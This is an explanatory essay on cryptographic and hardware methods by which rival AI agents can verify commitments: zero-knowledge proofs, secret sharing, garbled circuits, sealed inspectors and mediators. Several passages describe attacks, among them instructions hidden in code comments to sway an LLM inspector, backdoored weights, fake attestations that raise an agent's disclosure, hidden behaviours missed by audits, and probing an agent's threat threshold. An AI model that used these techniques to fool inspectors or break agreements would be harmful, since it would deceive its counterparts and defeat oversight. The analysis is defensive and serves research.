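Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof ties an output to some set of committed weights, but doesn't establish that those weights are the advertised model's or that the revealer did the computation a model of the advertised size would need. A rival may not care about the model's size, but it does care whether the committed weights belong to the agent it will deal with. A revealer could prove favorable facts about an honest agent and then send a different agent to the negotiation. Arms inspectors have the same problem when they need to know that a reference warhead is genuine.

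The revealer can solve this by attaching a proof to every action, all tied to the same commitment. A two-minute delay is tolerable for a contract that takes days to negotiate, but not for an agent that trades every second. The commitment also has to cover the agent's instructions and any tools that can change its decisions.

Even then, a proved score is still a test result, and it can miss a hidden breach as easily as black-box tests can. Catching an agent that breaks its promise on one input in a million takes three million random tests. At 131 seconds per proof, proving their results would take a single chip more than 12 years.

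### Properties nobody can write down

To prove more than test scores, the revealer needs a precise statement about all inputs. Canetti and colleagues chose mechanisms partly because economists agree on what to prove about them. They note that in many other applications it is unclear exactly what the statement should be. They also exclude cases where a regulator wants to judge whether a rule respects the spirit of the law, because someone has to look at the rule itself.

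Nobody can yet write the statement "will keep the agreement" as a circuit for a language-model agent, because someone would first have to define what keeping the agreement means in every situation the agent might meet. Even with a definition, nobody can yet formally prove that a large network satisfies it.

A small separate program is much easier to prove things about. An inspector that checked every input of the delivery program described earlier would learn the revealer's lowest price for each of the 50 goods. The revealer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the program delivers every good at any price of $800 or more. The inspector can rely on this promise while learning only that none of the 50 minimum prices is above $800.

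### What a true statement gives away

Knowing the $800 figure still helps a buyer, who now has no reason to offer more. The revealer would do better to prove the weakest statement that secures the deal, perhaps the same promise with a limit of $950.

A rival can also infer hidden information by combining proved facts with an outcome. In the two-part pricing example, suppose the hidden prices are 30 and 50, and a buyer gets the item for certain. The buyer learns that the total is 80 and already knows that s₁ ≤ s₂, so it can work out that s₁ is at most 40. An earlier version of the paper by Canetti and colleagues described a more extreme case, a mechanism that secretly gives some participants' interests more importance than others'. Anyone who sees a single outcome and the reports behind it can calculate exactly how much importance each participant gets. The designer can't prevent this with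 a better proof, because the outcome itself reveals the information. The risk grows as an agent proves more facts over time.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also restore the pressure to disclose, which can hurt an agent that proves nothing. In the example of the disputed territory, the proofs would let a strong country 2 prove its strength without exposing its weak point. Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that country 2 is strong. Without proofs, country 1 offers 50 either way, because offering 20 would leave it with only 45 on average. With proofs, country 1 offers 50 only if country 2 proves its strength, so a weak country 2 gets 20 instead of 50.

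## Computing a joint answer from two private programs

In the hidden-price example, a zero-knowledge proof protected the seller but not the buyer. Secure multiparty computation protects both with a protocol that takes a private input from each and produces an agreed result. Under the definition in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), no party learns anything about the others' inputs beyond what the result reveals. Because the result can depend on both secrets, the protocol can answer questions that neither agent could answer alone, such as whether both programs would honour a given deal.

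### Splitting a secret into shares

In secret sharing, each party splits its secret number into two random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends the other to its counterpart. Suppose A's program contains the number 6 and B's contains 7, and all sums are modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. A keeps 81 and sends B 25, since 81 + 25 = 106, which counts as 6. B keeps 67 and sends A 40. Neither can work out the other's number from the piece it received.

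To add the two secrets, each party adds the pieces it holds. A gets 21 and B gets 92, and these add up to 13 modulo 100.

To multiply, they need shares of three more numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = ab, and neither party knows any of them. If x is A's secret and y is B's, the parties first reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. These tell them nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. They then use the identity

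xy = c + db + ea + de.

| | A's share | B's share | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| y | 40 | 67 | 7 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| b | 11 | 94 | 5 |
| c | 75 | 45 | 20 |
| xy | 1 | 41 | 42 |

Here d and e are both 2. A calculates 75 + 2 × 11 + 2 × 50 + 4 = 201, which leaves 1, and B calculates 45 + 2 × 94 + 2 × 54 = 341, which leaves 41. They use these shares in the next step and combine only the final answer. If they added the shares now, they would get 42, and A, who knows that x is 6, could work out that y is 7 or 57. Any program that runs for a fixed number of steps can be broken down into additions and multiplications, so the method works for whole programs.

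Each multiplication uses up a fresh a, b and c. The parties can create these with further cryptography or get them from a dealer who never sees their inputs. But if the dealer told A the value of b, A could compute B's secret, which is e + b.

### Garbled circuits and computing on encrypted data

Garbled circuits suit yes-or-no logic. Suppose A's bit is 1 if its program would deliver the goods, B's bit is 1 if its program would pay, and the two agents want to know whether both bits are 1.

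1. A picks two random keys for each bit, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1, and two more for the answer.
2. For each of the four combinations of bits, A locks the correct answer key with the matching pair of input keys. It shuffles the four locked entries and sends them to B.
3. A sends the key for its own bit. B gets the key for its bit through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets B receive one of two keys without A learning which.
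4. B can unlock only one entry. It contains an answer key, and A tells B which answer key means yes.

In a larger circuit, the answer key from one step serves as an input key for the next.

With fully homomorphic encryption, one party encrypts its input and the other computes on it without decrypting it. Only the first party can read the result. The exponents in the Schnorr protocol can be added in a similar way, since multiplying 2³ by 2⁴ gives 2⁷ without anyone extracting the exponents. A fully homomorphic scheme supports multiplication as well as addition, and Gentry built the first one in 2009.

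Secret sharing needs a lot of traffic, because the parties exchange messages throughout the calculation. Homomorphic encryption needs few messages but far more computation.

### Running two agents against each other

With these tools, two agents can do without the shared computer in Tennenholtz's model. Each agent enters its program, and the protocol runs the two against each other and reveals only the outcome. An agent that is good at reading code gains no advantage, because it never receives the other's code.

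The agents can also test a property of their programs. CliqueBot's decision, for example, depends only on whether the two programs are identical. Each agent can reduce its program to a 256-bit fingerprint and enter that into the joint computation. If the fingerprints differ, each agent learns only that the programs differ. If they match, each already has the other's code. The comparison takes 255 "and" operations, plus others that, as Jandali and colleagues note, a garbled circuit handles with almost no extra work.

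The running time must not depend on the secrets, so the protocol always has to run for the longest time either program might need. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) measured a similar slowdown for one operation in a neural network. Padding the operation so that its size revealed nothing about the hidden values raised its running time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

### Replacing a mediator

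Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use such a protocol to replace a trusted mediator. Their example is the game of Chicken, with these payoffs:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player averages 2.5 if both choose at random in equilibrium, and 3 if they toss a public coin to decide who swerves. A mediator can raise the average to 3⅓ by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with equal probability, and privately telling each player its own move. A player told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so it obeys. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so it expects 2.5 whether or not it obeys and has no reason to disobey.

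The players can replace the mediator as follows:

1. A encrypts the three pairs of moves, shuffles them and sends them to B.
2. B picks a pair, re-encrypts A's move so that A can't tell which pair it came from, and sends it back.
3. A decrypts its move.
4. A reveals B's half of all three pairs, in the shuffled order, and B reads the one it picked.

B sees two "swerve" moves and one "drive on". If B's own move is "swerve", it can't tell which of the two matching pairs it picked, so it doesn't know A's move. Zero-knowledge proofs confirm that both players followed the steps. The exchange takes five messages.

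Dodis and colleagues prove that, if secure two-party protocols exist, two players can get the same payoffs without a mediator as they would with any mediator whose advice is in each player's interest to follow. The result is a "computational Nash equilibrium", in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. The limit on computing power is essential because two players with unlimited power could break the encryption, and in general they can't replace a mediator just by talking.

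In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) define when a game played with cryptography represents a simpler one played with, say, sealed envelopes. They prove that when it does, every Nash equilibrium of the simpler game has a counterpart in the cryptographic one. A designer can therefore study the incentives in the envelope game and check the cryptography separately.

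But replacing sealed envelopes with cryptography can add equilibria to a game. In one example, both players want to pick the same number, and the first seals its choice before the second chooses. The second player would have to guess if the envelope were real, but with cryptography the first can deliberately use a key that the second already knows, so the second can read the number and match it every time. Agents could use the same trick to pass each other information that the designer meant to keep sealed.

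### Entering one program and running another

The protocol computes a correct answer about the programs that the agents enter, but nothing forces them to run those programs afterwards. Dodis and colleagues say similarly of their own protocol that cryptography can't enforce honest behaviour, because a player caught cheating still chooses its own move. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the agents can prove that the programs they enter and the programs they later run match the same commitments. They can also have the protocol carry out the deal if each enters a signed order along with its program, since the protocol can release both orders when the verdict is yes.

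An agent may gain by entering a dishonest program, even if it will run the program it enters. Suppose the agreed rule sets the price halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. If these are 60 and 100, the price is 80, but a buyer that enters a maximum of 70 pays only 65. A trusted mediator using this rule would face the same problem, so the parties need a better rule, such as having the seller commit to a fixed price first.

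Deposits can make honest play worthwhile. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo (2026) have both players pay a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money by fixed rules. The contract publicly recommends an outcome. After the game, each player reports whether the other followed the recommendation, and a player gets its deposit back only if the other confirms that it did. In the game above, the contract could tell both to swerve. A player that drives on would gain 1 but lose its deposit, which their formula sets at 2, so both swerve and each earns 4, more than with the mediator.

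The contract doesn't have to observe the game, but each player controls the other's deposit and can threaten to withhold confirmation unless paid. A second smart contract can make that threat binding. Hubáček and Yeo show that their protocol is safe from such extortion in a one-off game if every recommended outcome gives both players the same payoff. They assume that the players can't hide their identities and that a court can punish extortion.

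### Learning the answer first

In most protocols one party learns the answer before the other and can then quit. Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't fully prevent this, even when all they want is a fair coin toss. In a protocol with r rounds, one party can bias the toss by on the order of 1/r by quitting at the right moment, so adding rounds reduces the bias but never removes it.

In the Chicken protocol, A learns its move first. If A is told to swerve, it might quit and hope for something better. Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player respond with the move that most limits the quitter's payoff. If A quits, B drives on, and A can get at most 1, compared with the 2.5 it expects from continuing. The threat is credible because B earns 5 if A swerves.

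In other games the punishment would hurt the punisher too, so a quitter may not believe the threat. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, prove that a protocol can replace a mediator without such empty threats only if each piece of advice is worth at least as much to the player who receives it as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. They construct games in which the most attractive deals don't meet this condition. Suppose a deal is worth 9 to a player on average, but one piece of advice is worth 6, and the game's only Nash equilibrium gives the player 8. A player that receives the bad advice will quit, because it expects to get 8 after quitting.

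Halpern and colleagues avoid empty threats with a simpler protocol. In Chicken, A would seal a random bit, B would announce one, and A would open the seal. The sum of the bits would determine who swerves. If A refused to open the seal, they would play the equilibrium that is worst for A, in which A swerves, B drives on, and neither has a reason to do otherwise. But this protocol can only choose among existing equilibria, so each player would average 3 instead of 3⅓.

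When two agents, A and B, compute a joint answer to check a deal, quitting early does the most harm if the answer is useful on its own. For example, if the answer shows whether B would accept a lower price, A can learn this and quit before B gets anything. Quitting does less harm when the answer is a completed contract that needs both signatures, because the agents can keep the contract from taking effect until both have it.

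### What the answer gives away

The result of a perfectly secure protocol can reveal a secret, just as a proved statement can. In the split-the-difference example, a buyer that entered 100 and sees a price of 80 can calculate that the seller's minimum is 60. The agents would reveal less by asking only whether both would accept a price of 80. If the answer is yes, the buyer learns only that the seller's minimum is at most 80.

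The joint computation can leak more when the programs can read each other. Agent A could submit a program that cooperates if B's code contains a maximum price above 80 and defects otherwise. A then learns one bit of B's secret from whether its own program cooperated. Releasing only whether both programs cooperated doesn't prevent this, because if B's program cooperates either way, that result reveals the same bit. The agents should agree on a narrow input format, such as a list of prices, unless they trust each other not to submit programs that extract secrets.

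### What it costs to run a language model this way

Recent systems can run language models with up to a few billion parameters, but slowly. The table shows the resources needed for one pass over a short text, which produces one new token (a word or part of a word). It includes results from *TurboFHE* by You, Yang and colleagues (2026) and from Themis, which Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*.

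| Source | Method | Model and text length | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Secret sharing | GPT-2, 128 tokens | 1.07 s | 0.78 GB of traffic per party, 11.9 GB of setup material |
| Ma and colleagues | Secret sharing | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB of setup material |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 366 s on one H100 chip | 58.9 GiB of chip memory |
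| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 94.5 s on one H100, 25.3 s on eight | |

The setup material consists of single-use random values like a, b and c, so the parties need a new supply for every pass. The secret-sharing times don't include the time to create these values.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that homomorphic encryption makes language models run about 10,000 times slower. At that ratio, the 94.5 seconds would be about a hundredth of a second without encryption. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking.

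The figures also understate the resources two rivals would need, because Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public by default and Fan and colleagues don't try to hide them. Ma and colleagues also tested BOLT, an older system that protects both the weights and the text. BOLT took about five to six minutes and 58 GB of traffic to run BERT, a much smaller model, on 128 tokens, though it used only ordinary processors.

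Most systems, including Themis and FuseFSS, also assume that the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. Rivals may break the protocol, and guarding against that adds a lot of overhead. FuseFSS also assumes that its two computers don't collude, which is reasonable if rivals run them, but it relies on a dealer for the setup material. Distance adds more delay. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base in 1.15 seconds on their own machines but project 9.9 seconds over a long-distance network.

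Negotiating agents must run the model again for every token they write. Ma and colleagues' shortest test with Llama-3.1-8B, on 16 tokens, took 6.2 seconds and used 83 GB of setup material. If each new token required the same time and material, a 500-token exchange would take about 52 minutes and use 42 terabytes. A system designed to generate text could probably reduce both.

The largest model in Das and colleagues' review has 13 billion parameters, while the largest production models have more than a trillion. Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours per token and terabytes of traffic for setup. Models that use only some of their parts for each token may help. *SecMoE* (2026) hides which part the model uses, since that choice could reveal something about the text. With this method, a model was made 63 times larger while its running time increased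 only 15.2 times.

### Checks that agents can afford now

Joint checks on prices, program fingerprints and short programs are already practical for agents. Suppose a buyer and a seller want to know which of 50 goods they could trade, and each has a secret whole-dollar limit of up to $1,000 for each good. A garbled circuit needs about 500 AND operations to compare all the limits. Very small neural networks are also practical to run jointly. In *Federated Inference* (2026), they took less than a second with two parties and several seconds with five, not counting network delays.

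A model the size of GPT-2 could judge a short message in seconds. An 8-billion-parameter model could take between ten seconds and several minutes to give a one-word verdict on a short clause, which may be worthwhile for a large contract if both sides accept the weaker security. Searching for rare breaches is impractical because the three million tests needed for a one-in-a-million breach, at 10.6 seconds each, would take about a year and use about 480 petabytes of setup material.

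Two agents built on large models can still use joint computation by entering only short delegate programs, if each can be sure the other's large model won't override its delegate.

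## Neutral inspectors that report only a verdict

Joint computation is still too slow for a large model to read two long programs. A third party that reads both programs unencrypted and reports only a verdict could give the agents an answer far sooner. Businesses use auditors and lawyers this way, but a person can't prove they have forgotten what they read. If the inspector is a program, both sides can examine it beforehand, restrict it to a one-word answer and erase it afterwards.

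### How an inspection works

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using a capable AI model as the trusted third party. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data insecurely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. Two rival agents could use the same method:

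1. They agree on an inspecting model, the exact question, the format of the inputs and the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no".
2. They load the inspector into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches the agreed inspector.
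4. Each side encrypts its code and sends it in.
5. The inspector reads both programs and answers, and a filter blocks anything that isn't a permitted answer.
6. Both sides receive the verdict, and the environment erases everything else.

The erasure prevents later leaks. It also means the inspector can't treat an agent differently because of something it saw in an earlier session.

The forum post *Auditor in a box* points out that secure hardware guarantees only that the agreed program runs, not that it is the right program. The two sides therefore have to agree on every detail of the inspection beforehand.

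### Questions that no circuit expresses

The cryptographic methods only work for questions that someone can write as a circuit. An inspecting model can take a question in ordinary language, such as whether a program contains any way to cancel a confirmed booking. In another of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing, a question that nobody knows how to write as a circuit.

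An inspector that sees the whole program can also notice things the rival agent would not have thought to ask about. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives a valid proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. An agent that asks for proofs about a rival's code could similarly miss a clause it has never imagined.

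Sealed hardware is also much faster than cryptography. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which sealed hardware slows programs by less than 7%.

In exchange, the two sides have to trust both the chip and the model's judgement. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones. A question in ordinary language doesn't define a mathematical function exactly, so nobody can prove that the answer is right.

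### Mediators that act for the players

A verdict doesn't force anyone to act on it. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators that can act for the players as well as inform them. Each player chooses whether to let the mediator move for it or to move itself. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the definition of a mediator as a set of messages Mᵢ that each player i may send and, for every group C of players that send one, a joint strategy c_C that the mediator plays for that group. In the simplest version, the only message asks the mediator to act for the player, which Ivanov and colleagues call committing.

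Suppose a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both commit, and defects for a player that commits alone. With the payoffs used earlier, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A commits** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A does at least as well by committing as by not committing, and strictly better if B commits. Both therefore commit and earn 3 without having to read each other's code. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediator that achieves the highest possible total payoff and makes committing an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on a stricter kind of stability, in which no group of players can gain by deviating together.

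Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators alongside learning agents. When they trained a mediator only to maximize the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to commit, either because the mediator's plan didn't suit them or because they could exploit the agents that had committed. Adding constraints that protected each agent's interests solved this.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes weak mediators, which cannot verify players' reports, from strong ones, which can. An inspector that reads code could be a strong mediator. In the split-the-difference example, it could find the buyer's true limit if the buyer submitted the code it actually uses.

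### An arena for delegates

In a forum debate about whether superintelligent AIs could make deals, one participant suggested that the AIs send delegate programs to negotiate in an arena that reveals only the outcome. Because the delegates would be easy to read, the AIs themselves could stay unreadable. Neither side would receive the other's delegate.

Another participant objected that each AI would send a delegate that didn't know its owner's real goals, win as many concessions as possible and then break the deal. The first replied that if nobody respects the outcome, the form of the negotiation doesn't matter. The reply is fair, because the arena was meant to prevent exposure, not to enforce deals, but two rivals need both. The arena would work best if it carried out the deal itself, as Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator does. It could release both sides' signed orders together, as a joint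 computation could. This works for a trade in money or data, but not for a promise about how an agent will behave next year.

### Inspecting an invention and forgetting it

An inventor who wants funding has to show an investor the idea, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in the 1960s. Stephenson and colleagues propose to solve it by having AI agents negotiate in a trusted execution environment.

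In their model, an invention is worth ω with the investor's backing and α₀ω if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns α₀ω. With protection:

1. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. Inside the environment, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
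3. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

The agents split the gain from the deal equally, so the price is ω(1 + α₀)/2. If an invention is worth $10 million with backing and $4 million without, the investor pays $7 million, and each side is $3 million better off. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, and that both sides strictly prefer it to having no secure environment.

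The proof assumes that the agents bargain exactly as their owners want. Stephenson and colleagues then let the investor's agent make random errors. The inventor's agent refuses offers that are too low, and the budget limits the loss from offers that are too high. Suppose inventions are worth anything up to $10 million, and the right price is 60% of the value. Without a budget, the investor breaks even if errors range up to $4 million either way. With a budget of $6 million, the investor can tolerate errors of up to $6 million.

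The proof also assumes that the environment is secure. To make this more plausible, the two sides can split the secret among several hardware providers so that any k of them could reconstruct it, but fewer could not. If pₖ is the chance that k colluding providers are caught, and C is what each then loses, collusion doesn't pay as long as

(1 − pₖ) · ω/k ≤ pₖ · C.

Stephenson and colleagues assume k = 3, pₖ = 4.4% and C = $7.5 billion, and calculate that the scheme can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. They get the 4.4% by starting from a 0.5% chance of catching a single provider and assuming that conspiracies are much easier to spot. If three providers acting together were no easier to catch than three acting separately, the limit would be about $340 million.

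Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study the value of forgetting more generally. They add to ordinary games an imaginary pill that erases whichever memories a player chooses, and the other players can see that the player has taken it. Taking the pill can benefit a player, because others will share things with someone who is sure to forget them. For example, bidders can be more open with an auctioneer who will forget the losing bids. A program might keep a hidden copy of what it is supposed to forget, so Schlegel and Sun also rely on secure hardware.

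Under conditional disclosure, country 1 in the territorial dispute still knew the location of country 2's weak point after the deal and could attack it once its commitment lapsed. If a sealed inspector instead confirmed the strength of country 2's army and then forgot everything else, country 1 would never learn the location. Unlike an investor, country 1 doesn't need the secret even if the deal succeeds.

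### Trials so far

Duddu and He built a working version with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions about a private document, compared several parties' private lists and searched a private database. The models' answers could still leak secrets even though the memory was sealed. When Duddu and He sent queries designed to extract secrets, 49% to 100% of the answers contained secret text word for word, depending on the model and task. They then trained the models to resist such queries and had a second model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This cut the rate to 4% or less.

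Measured rates of paraphrased leaks were similarly low, but the same type of model was used to catch these leaks and to count them, so the count may be too low. The check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite took another 29.4, while answering a question about a document took 2 to 3 seconds. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time. An inspector that can answer only "yes" or "no" can leak far less information and wouldn't need the rewriting.

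AI developers have started to use sealed environments for safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August a "double-blind" test of one of its Gemini models, which hides the test questions from the developer and the model from the testers. Its partners include OpenMined and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The partners in these pilots want the tests to succeed, so the pilots show that the method is practical but not that it would withstand a hostile participant.

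Agents also have to be willing to disclose in a sealed environment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models, each acting for an inventor in 200 conversations. A judge model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the invention the agent revealed.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
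| It is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed, but their responses differed when it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed about 71% less than it did without an attestation. In a separate trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate in private formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents that couldn't.

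The attestations in the main experiment were fake, and the agents could not have known, because an agent sees only the text it receives and can't tell a sealed environment from a false description of one. The increase from 0.30 to 0.45 is therefore a danger, since a rival could get an agent to reveal more just by claiming the conversation was private. The agent's owner should check the attestation with ordinary software before sending the agent in, and then tell it how much to disclose.

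### Who builds and checks the inspector

If the inspector is a public model, both sides can study it and confirm that the environment is running it. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation in practice requires open models and open software. But either side can also practise on its own copy of a public model. If the inspector is private, its maker may have trained it to favour one side. The audits by Lamerton and Roger suggest that the other side would probably not detect this bias by testing the inspector.

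The two sides could build the inspector together and monitor each other's work, as in Dai's proposal for a joint successor. Training a capable model this way would take a lot of money and time. A comment on *Auditor in a box* suggests using five models from five companies in five countries, and releasing a verdict only if a majority agree. At least three would then have to collude to corrupt the result. Majority voting also reduces honest mistakes. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

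### Code written to sway the inspector

A language model inspector reads a program as text, so a dishonest agent can hide instructions to the inspector in the program's comments, names or data. A fixed output format doesn't prevent this, because the verdict the agent wants is one of the permitted outputs. If the inspector is public, the agent can also test thousands of versions in private and submit one that works. Shumailov and colleagues recognise this as a reason not to use open models.

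The environment could remove comments and scramble names before the inspector reads the code. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests, this barely reduced the accuracy of the best readers. The two sides could also commit to their code cryptographically before drawing an inspector at random from a long list. A cheat would then need code that fooled most of the models on the list, which is harder than fooling one, though attacks on one language model often work on similar ones. These defences also suit written programs better than weights, which can hide a trained response to a particular phrase.

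### Bribes and leaks

An inspector that the environment erases after one session has little use for a bribe, but the hardware providers could still benefit from one. Stephenson and colleagues' formula in effect calculates how large a bribe the providers would refuse.

A corrupt inspector can also leak information through the verdict. The comment on *Auditor in a box* gives the example of an inspector that falsely reports a violation whenever a company uses a certain training technique. The company can appeal and clear its name, but by then its rival knows that the company uses the technique. A single yes-or-no verdict can leak only one bit, though the bits add up over many inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspected side check that tests output only a little information, such as "pass" or "fail".

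As in joint computation, the running time can leak information, because a language model takes longer to write a longer answer. Duddu and He therefore have the model pad every answer to the same length.

### Evidence that the room is sealed

Neither side can directly observe the inspector delete what it has seen. The attestation shows that the inspector's program includes a step that deletes everything, but not that nobody copied the memory while the program was running. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips didn't guarantee erasure by themselves, so operators would have to isolate them and switch the power off between sessions.

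Attestations can also be false. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the secret keys that sign attestations from fully updated Intel machines. They needed physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. With the keys, they could produce valid attestations for programs running with no protection at all, and they also passed Nvidia's checks. They also broke protections on AMD's newest server chips. Physical access isn't always necessary, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

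So neither rival can safely submit its code to a machine that the other controls. The owner could read everything and still show a valid attestation. Manufacturers are unlikely to fix this soon. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. Intel has indicated that it can't correct the flaw in existing processors with an update.

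Instead, developers are trying to prove where a machine is and who looks after it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to show that a sealed environment is running in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds an endorsement from the organisation that hosts the machine. Both bring back a trusted third party, but the host only has to keep people away from the hardware. It doesn't have to judge the code or keep a secret it has read. Two companies can probably find a cloud provider they both trust to do that. The breaches also weaken Stephenson and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that stealing a secret takes three large providers with billions to lose, because a single technician at each might be enough.

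Rival governments may not trust any provider or chip maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for them that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre record fingerprints of all the traffic. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a separate facility check it in private. The same devices could help show that only a verdict left an inspection room, but the checking facility would still have to protect the data it received.

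### When the inspector is weaker than the agent

If inspectors have to be open models, some will be less capable than the agents they inspect. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, could check colourings of 1,000 random graphs, in which no two connected points may share a colour. It was right 35% of the time and accepted 14% of the correct colourings, though this is weak evidence about current models. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at writing code to check the colourings, which suggests that an inspector should use ordinary software for any part of a question that has an exact answer.

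An imperfect inspector can still keep an agent honest. Suppose Alice and Bobble from the trust game agree that she will hand over the money only if an inspector passes Bobble's AI, and the inspector always passes honest AIs. Bobble earns $25,000 if its AI cooperates. If the AI would defect, the inspector misses this with probability m, and Bobble earns $150,000 × m on average. Bobble therefore earns more on average by cooperating if the inspector misses fewer than one in six defecting AIs.

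Inspectors of neural networks haven't reached that standard. In the *AuditBench* experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools missed 42% of hidden behaviours, though a stronger auditor would presumably do better. Alice could also require a deposit that Bobble loses if its AI fails inspection. At a 42% miss rate, a deposit of about $66,000 would make cheating unprofitable. But if the inspector sometimes failed honest AIs, honest companies would lose deposits too, and some would refuse to take part.

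A sealed environment can also give an inspector access to more evidence. In the auditing games described earlier, access to the training data helped auditors far more than access to the weights did. A company would rarely give its training data to a rival, but it might let an inspector search the data if the inspector kept none of it afterward. The company could leave out incriminating documents, so it would also have to prove that the data was complete.

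The two sides can also make the inspector's job easier by submitting short delegates and telling it to answer "no" whenever it doesn't fully understand one. That instruction gives each side a reason to write clearly.

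## What many small answers add up to

A yes-or-no verdict leaks at most one bit, but rivals that deal with each other for years will ask many questions. A series of verdicts can reveal an agent's secret even if any one of them would have been safe to give alone.

### Finding a threshold in ten questions

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so k answers can separate up to 2^k candidates. Suppose a rival wants to know how large a threat must be before an agent gives in, so it can threaten just enough. On a 1,000-step scale of harm, the agent's threshold is 637, so it refuses a threat of 636 and gives in to one of 637. The rival always asks about the middle of the remaining range.

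| Would the agent refuse a threat of this size? | Answer | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | 500 |
| 750 | No | 250 |
| 625 | Yes | 125 |
| 688 | No | 63 |
| 657 | No | 32 |
| 641 | No | 16 |
| 633 | Yes | 8 |
| 637 | No | 4 |
| 635 | Yes | 2 |
| 636 | Yes | 1 |

Ten yes-or-no questions are enough for the rival to find a threshold anywhere on a scale of up to 1,024 steps, because each answer can halve the remaining range and 2^10 is 1,024. On a scale of a million steps, the rival would need only 20.

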